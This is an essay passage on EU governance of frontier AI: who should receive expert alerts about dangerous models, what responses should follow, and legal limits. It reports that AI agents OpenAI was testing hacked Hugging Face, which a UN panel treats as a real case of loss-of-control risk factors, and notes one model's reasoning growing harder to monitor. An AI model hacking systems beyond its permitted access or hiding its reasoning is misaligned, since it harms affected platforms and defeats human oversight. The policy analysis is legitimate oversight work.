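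Other financial authorities took the same approach. On 31 August, the Financial Stability Board told the G20 countries that cyber risk from the most capable AI models was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). Its chair, Andrew Bailey, urged financial firms and technology providers to prepare for attacks that disrupt many firms at once.

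These authorities can make a bank install a software patch sooner, but they have much less influence over the company that writes the patch. They also do not supervise how an AI company trains its models. Clancy (2026) reported in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* that, five months after the ESRB published its warning, people were still urging European authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

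The ESRB also wanted measures to give the EU timely access to new models, so that European institutions could find their own weaknesses before attackers did. That access depends partly on the US government. According to the ESRB, Anthropic withdrew access to its latest models, citing US export controls that restricted them to US nationals. The EU got access to the company's most powerful model only after three months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). An American company could therefore face both an EU demand to test a model and a US ban on sharing it.

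### An alert that nobody has to answer

In September 2026 another group of experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, raised an alarm about a specific incident. The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. Its first brief dealt with an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The hack took place between May and July, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

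The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that three conditions for losing control of AI were all present in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The experts concluded that stopping this incident was no assurance that people could control more capable agents. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat uncertainty about it as evidence of safety.

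The brief is better than an EU alert in some ways. The UN panel published it immediately, named the company, and did not need UN officials to approve its findings. The panel could also examine the whole system around the agents. An EU alert must be about a general-purpose model, which is awkward if the danger comes mostly from the tools and permissions a company has given an agent.

But the UN panel's mandate is to be "non-prescriptive", and nobody has a duty to reply. OpenAI does not have to say whether it accepts the findings, and no government has to say what it will do about them. Eighteen days after the brief, the EU's panel discussed loss of control with Commissioner Virkkunen, and the AI Office then questioned the companies. The brief may have helped, but the Commission had been commenting on the incidents since July and might have asked the same questions anyway.

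The EU's panel could give such findings more force by citing them in an alert of its own. The AI Office would then have to decide within two weeks whether to act on them.

### Who should receive the alert

| Possible addressee | Power to act | Conflict of interest | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Can question the company, test the model and restrict its sale | An alert may suggest that it missed something | Days to weeks |
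| The company | Can fix, limit or withdraw the model | Loses money if it acts | Hours to days |
| Member states, through the AI Board | Little direct power over general-purpose models | May want to protect a national company or attract investment | Months between meetings |
| European Parliament | Can question the Commission and change the law | Party politics | Weeks for a hearing, years for a law |
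| Financial and cybersecurity authorities | Can help likely victims protect themselves | Little, unless they failed to prepare | Days |

No addressee is best on all three counts. The company can act fastest and needs the technical details in any case, but it would be judging its own product. Martino Lena points out that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and that Anthropic did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. Both decisions may be defensible, but the companies made them largely on their own terms. If an alert went only to the company, it would make the next decision the same way.

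The AI Office's conflict of interest is milder. It may be reluctant to admit that it overlooked a model, and it needs the companies' goodwill because it enforces the Act largely through a code of practice that they sign voluntarily. Sending copies of the alert to other bodies can offset some of this conflict. The AI Board should get a copy straight away, but it can't be the main addressee because it meets too rarely. Uuk reports that after its meeting on 18 November 2026, the Board did not expect to meet again until early March.

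Parliament needs to know that an alert exists and when the AI Office must reply, but it usually doesn't need the technical details. Cybersecurity authorities should receive whatever information helps them protect likely victims. If an alert concerns a payment system, financial supervisors should receive such information too.

Only the AI Office should have a duty to reply. If all five recipients had that duty, each could reasonably wait to see what the others did.

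### What should follow an alert

The response to an alert could range from a one-line acknowledgement to a temporary ban. Suppose a model will cause €1 billion of damage over six months if the alert is right, and none if it is wrong. The figures in the table are invented, but show how the trade-off changes as the response gets stronger. The second column lists the cost of each response, which the AI Office either pays or imposes on the company and its customers, whether or not the danger is real.

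| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Damage if the danger is real and nobody does more | Better than doing nothing if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Almost nothing | €1 billion | – |
| Reasoned public reply | €0.2 million | €980 million | 1% |
| Mandatory questions and tests | €4 million | €800 million | 2% |
| Presumption of designation | €30 million | €600 million | 7.5% |
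| Temporary restriction | €300 million | €100 million | 33% |

For example, a restriction that costs €300 million and prevents €900 million of damage is worthwhile only if the chance that the danger is real exceeds one third. Even then, another measure may be better. At a 40% chance, the expected gain is €60 million from a restriction and €130 million from designation.

An acknowledgement only proves that the alert arrived, while a public reply that gives reasons lets outsiders check them. A public reply can harm an innocent company by linking its name to a danger, but it may also repair the company's reputation if it clearly explains why the experts were wrong.

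Mandatory questions and tests are the natural response to an alert. The panel needs only a "reason to suspect" a danger, which may mean a chance of 10% or 20%. At 10%, questions and tests give the best result of the five responses in the table. They also produce the evidence the AI Office needs to decide whether to take stronger action. Under Article 90 (ai-act-law.eu), the Commission doesn't currently have to do either, but lawmakers could require at least a request for information unless the AI Office publishes a good reason not to send one.

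Most of the published proposals from 2026 would also improve the evidence. According to Uuk, the civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies report, including how much computing power they use. Hungary proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points at which companies make judgement calls about safety, so that they have to disclose and justify each one. For instance, when GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous request in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious, but outsiders comparing test scores need to know about it.

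Another source is the serious-incident reports that providers of models in the systemic-risk class must already file, as artificialintelligenceact.eu notes. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, cited aviation and medicine as fields that learned to manage danger partly through such reports. If the AI Office passed them on promptly, the scientific panel would not have to rely on newspapers to learn of incidents. But these proposals mainly concern how authorities learn about a danger, and do less to settle who must respond when experts raise one.

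A presumption of designation would help with models below the computing threshold, but it would add nothing for a model already in the systemic-risk class. If the panel sent an alert that a model belonged in the class, the Commission would have to designate it within, say, 60 days unless the company or the AI Office showed that the experts were wrong. The Act already uses a presumption for models above 10^25 operations. A mistaken designation would do moderate harm, because the company would have to assess risks and improve its security but could keep selling the model.

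A temporary restriction could prevent the most damage but is also the easiest measure to regret. Hospitals and banks may depend on the model, and some may be using it to find flaws in their own software. An EU ban would also do little to stop criminals who use the model from outside the EU. The Commission should therefore restrict a model only in an emergency or when the Commission has test results, and the restriction should expire after a few weeks unless the Commission renews it.

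### One alert under two sets of rules

Suppose a company sells a model that is already in the systemic-risk class. University researchers find that it can take over the remote-control software that water companies use in six countries. Thirty-four of the panel's 60 members vote to send an alert, which reaches the AI Office on day 0. The office is busy and unsure whether the researchers are right.

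| Day | Current rules | Act or explain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI Office receives the alert | The company, the AI Board and cybersecurity authorities also receive what they need; Parliament learns that an alert exists |
| 2 | – | The AI Office acknowledges the alert and asks the panel all its questions at once |
| 7 | – | The panel answers, and the company sends its comments |
| 12 | The AI Office asks the panel for the researchers' test records | – |
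| 14 | – | The AI Office demands the company's own test results or publishes its reasons for closing the alert |
| 20 | The panel sends the records, and a new two-week period begins | – |
| 21 | – | If the AI Office closed the alert, the panel publishes whether it accepts the reasons |
| 34 | The AI Office demands the company's test results or closes the alert without giving reasons | – |
| 45 | No deadline for further steps | If the AI Office acted, it reports what it found and what it will do next |

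If the office is convinced from the start, it can write to the company on day 3 under either set of rules, and act-or-explain adds only some paperwork. If the office hesitates, it must decide 20 days earlier under act-or-explain, because its questions to the panel no longer restart the time limit.

Now suppose the researchers made a mistake. On day 7 the company shows that they had tested an old version of the control software that no water company still runs. Under act or explain, the AI Office publishes this on day 14 and closes the alert. Under the current rules, it might close the alert on day 34 without telling the panel why, and the panel might send the same mistaken alert again.

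The company could also replace the model on day 25. Under the current rules, the AI Office could then close the alert because the model named in it was no longer on sale. In the act-or-explain version, the alert would carry over to the new model until the company showed that the problem had gone.

Even 14 days may be too long when a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack within hours. The panel should be able to mark an alert as urgent, which would give the AI Office perhaps three days to reply.

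The panel would also have to judge the AI Office's reasons fairly, so members who did not work on the alert could make the first assessment. Unlike the ESRB's graders, they should say whether there was no danger, or whether the danger remains but the office had a good excuse for not acting.

### Too many alerts and biased experts

Officials who receive too many alerts may stop reading them carefully. The work itself would be manageable, because if each alert took three people two weeks, ten alerts a year would take 60 working weeks, or between one and two full-time staff. The need for 31 votes also makes a large number of alerts unlikely.

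General warnings may cause more fatigue. In 2026, British authorities issued one about AI and cyberattacks in May, followed by the ESRB in July and the Financial Stability Board in August. The UN panel published its brief on AI agents in September. A bank's security chief could reasonably feel the fourth message added little to the first. An alert that names a model and a specific danger gives the reader something to check.

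The worry that experts will bring their politics with them is harder to answer. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticised an earlier report by the UN panel for defining AI in a way that leaves out the people who build it. Salvaggio argued that the panel had made a political choice in trying to be neutral. The same could happen in an alert. A model's ability to break into a server is a question of fact, but whether the resulting risk is acceptable also depends on how much people value what the model does for them.

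The panel could reduce this problem by separating its test results from its judgements and by publishing dissenting views where confidentiality allows. A duty to reply would also help, because the AI Office could explain publicly where it thought the experts had gone beyond the evidence. If an alert leads only to questions and tests, biased experts can waste a company's time but cannot take its product off the market.

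### What EU law allows

A company has the right to be heard before the EU takes a decision that harms it. Under Article 94 of the AI Act and the product law it refers to, the company normally gets at least ten working days to respond to a planned measure, except in urgent cases. The AI Office also has about two weeks to process a complete alert, so it could send questions in that time but could rarely restrict a model.

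The panel probably doesn't have to hear the company before sending an alert, because an alert is not a decision. It would still be fair to let the company comment before anything becomes public, as in the example above. But if an alert accuses a company of hiding evidence, the AI Office should secure the documents before the company learns of the accusation.

EU law also limits how much power the Commission can give to experts. The case law against giving outside bodies wide discretion, which was also an argument against binding powers for the ESRB, dates from 1958 and has become somewhat less strict. In 2014 the Court of Justice let the EU's securities agency keep its power to ban short selling in an emergency because the law set precise conditions for using it. But a rule that removed a model from the market whenever 31 experts voted for an alert would probably still exceed the limits,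 since the experts would be weighing public safety against the interests of the company and its customers.

A duty to give reasons avoids this problem because the Commission still decides. A presumption of designation should also be acceptable if the Commission can reject it on the evidence.

The presumption would require the Parliament and the Council to amend the AI Act. The duty to give reasons would probably need only a change to the Commission's own Implementing Regulation, which already contains similar duties. A committee of member states would have to give its opinion on the change, but the Commission would have to propose it, and the AI Office is part of the Commission.
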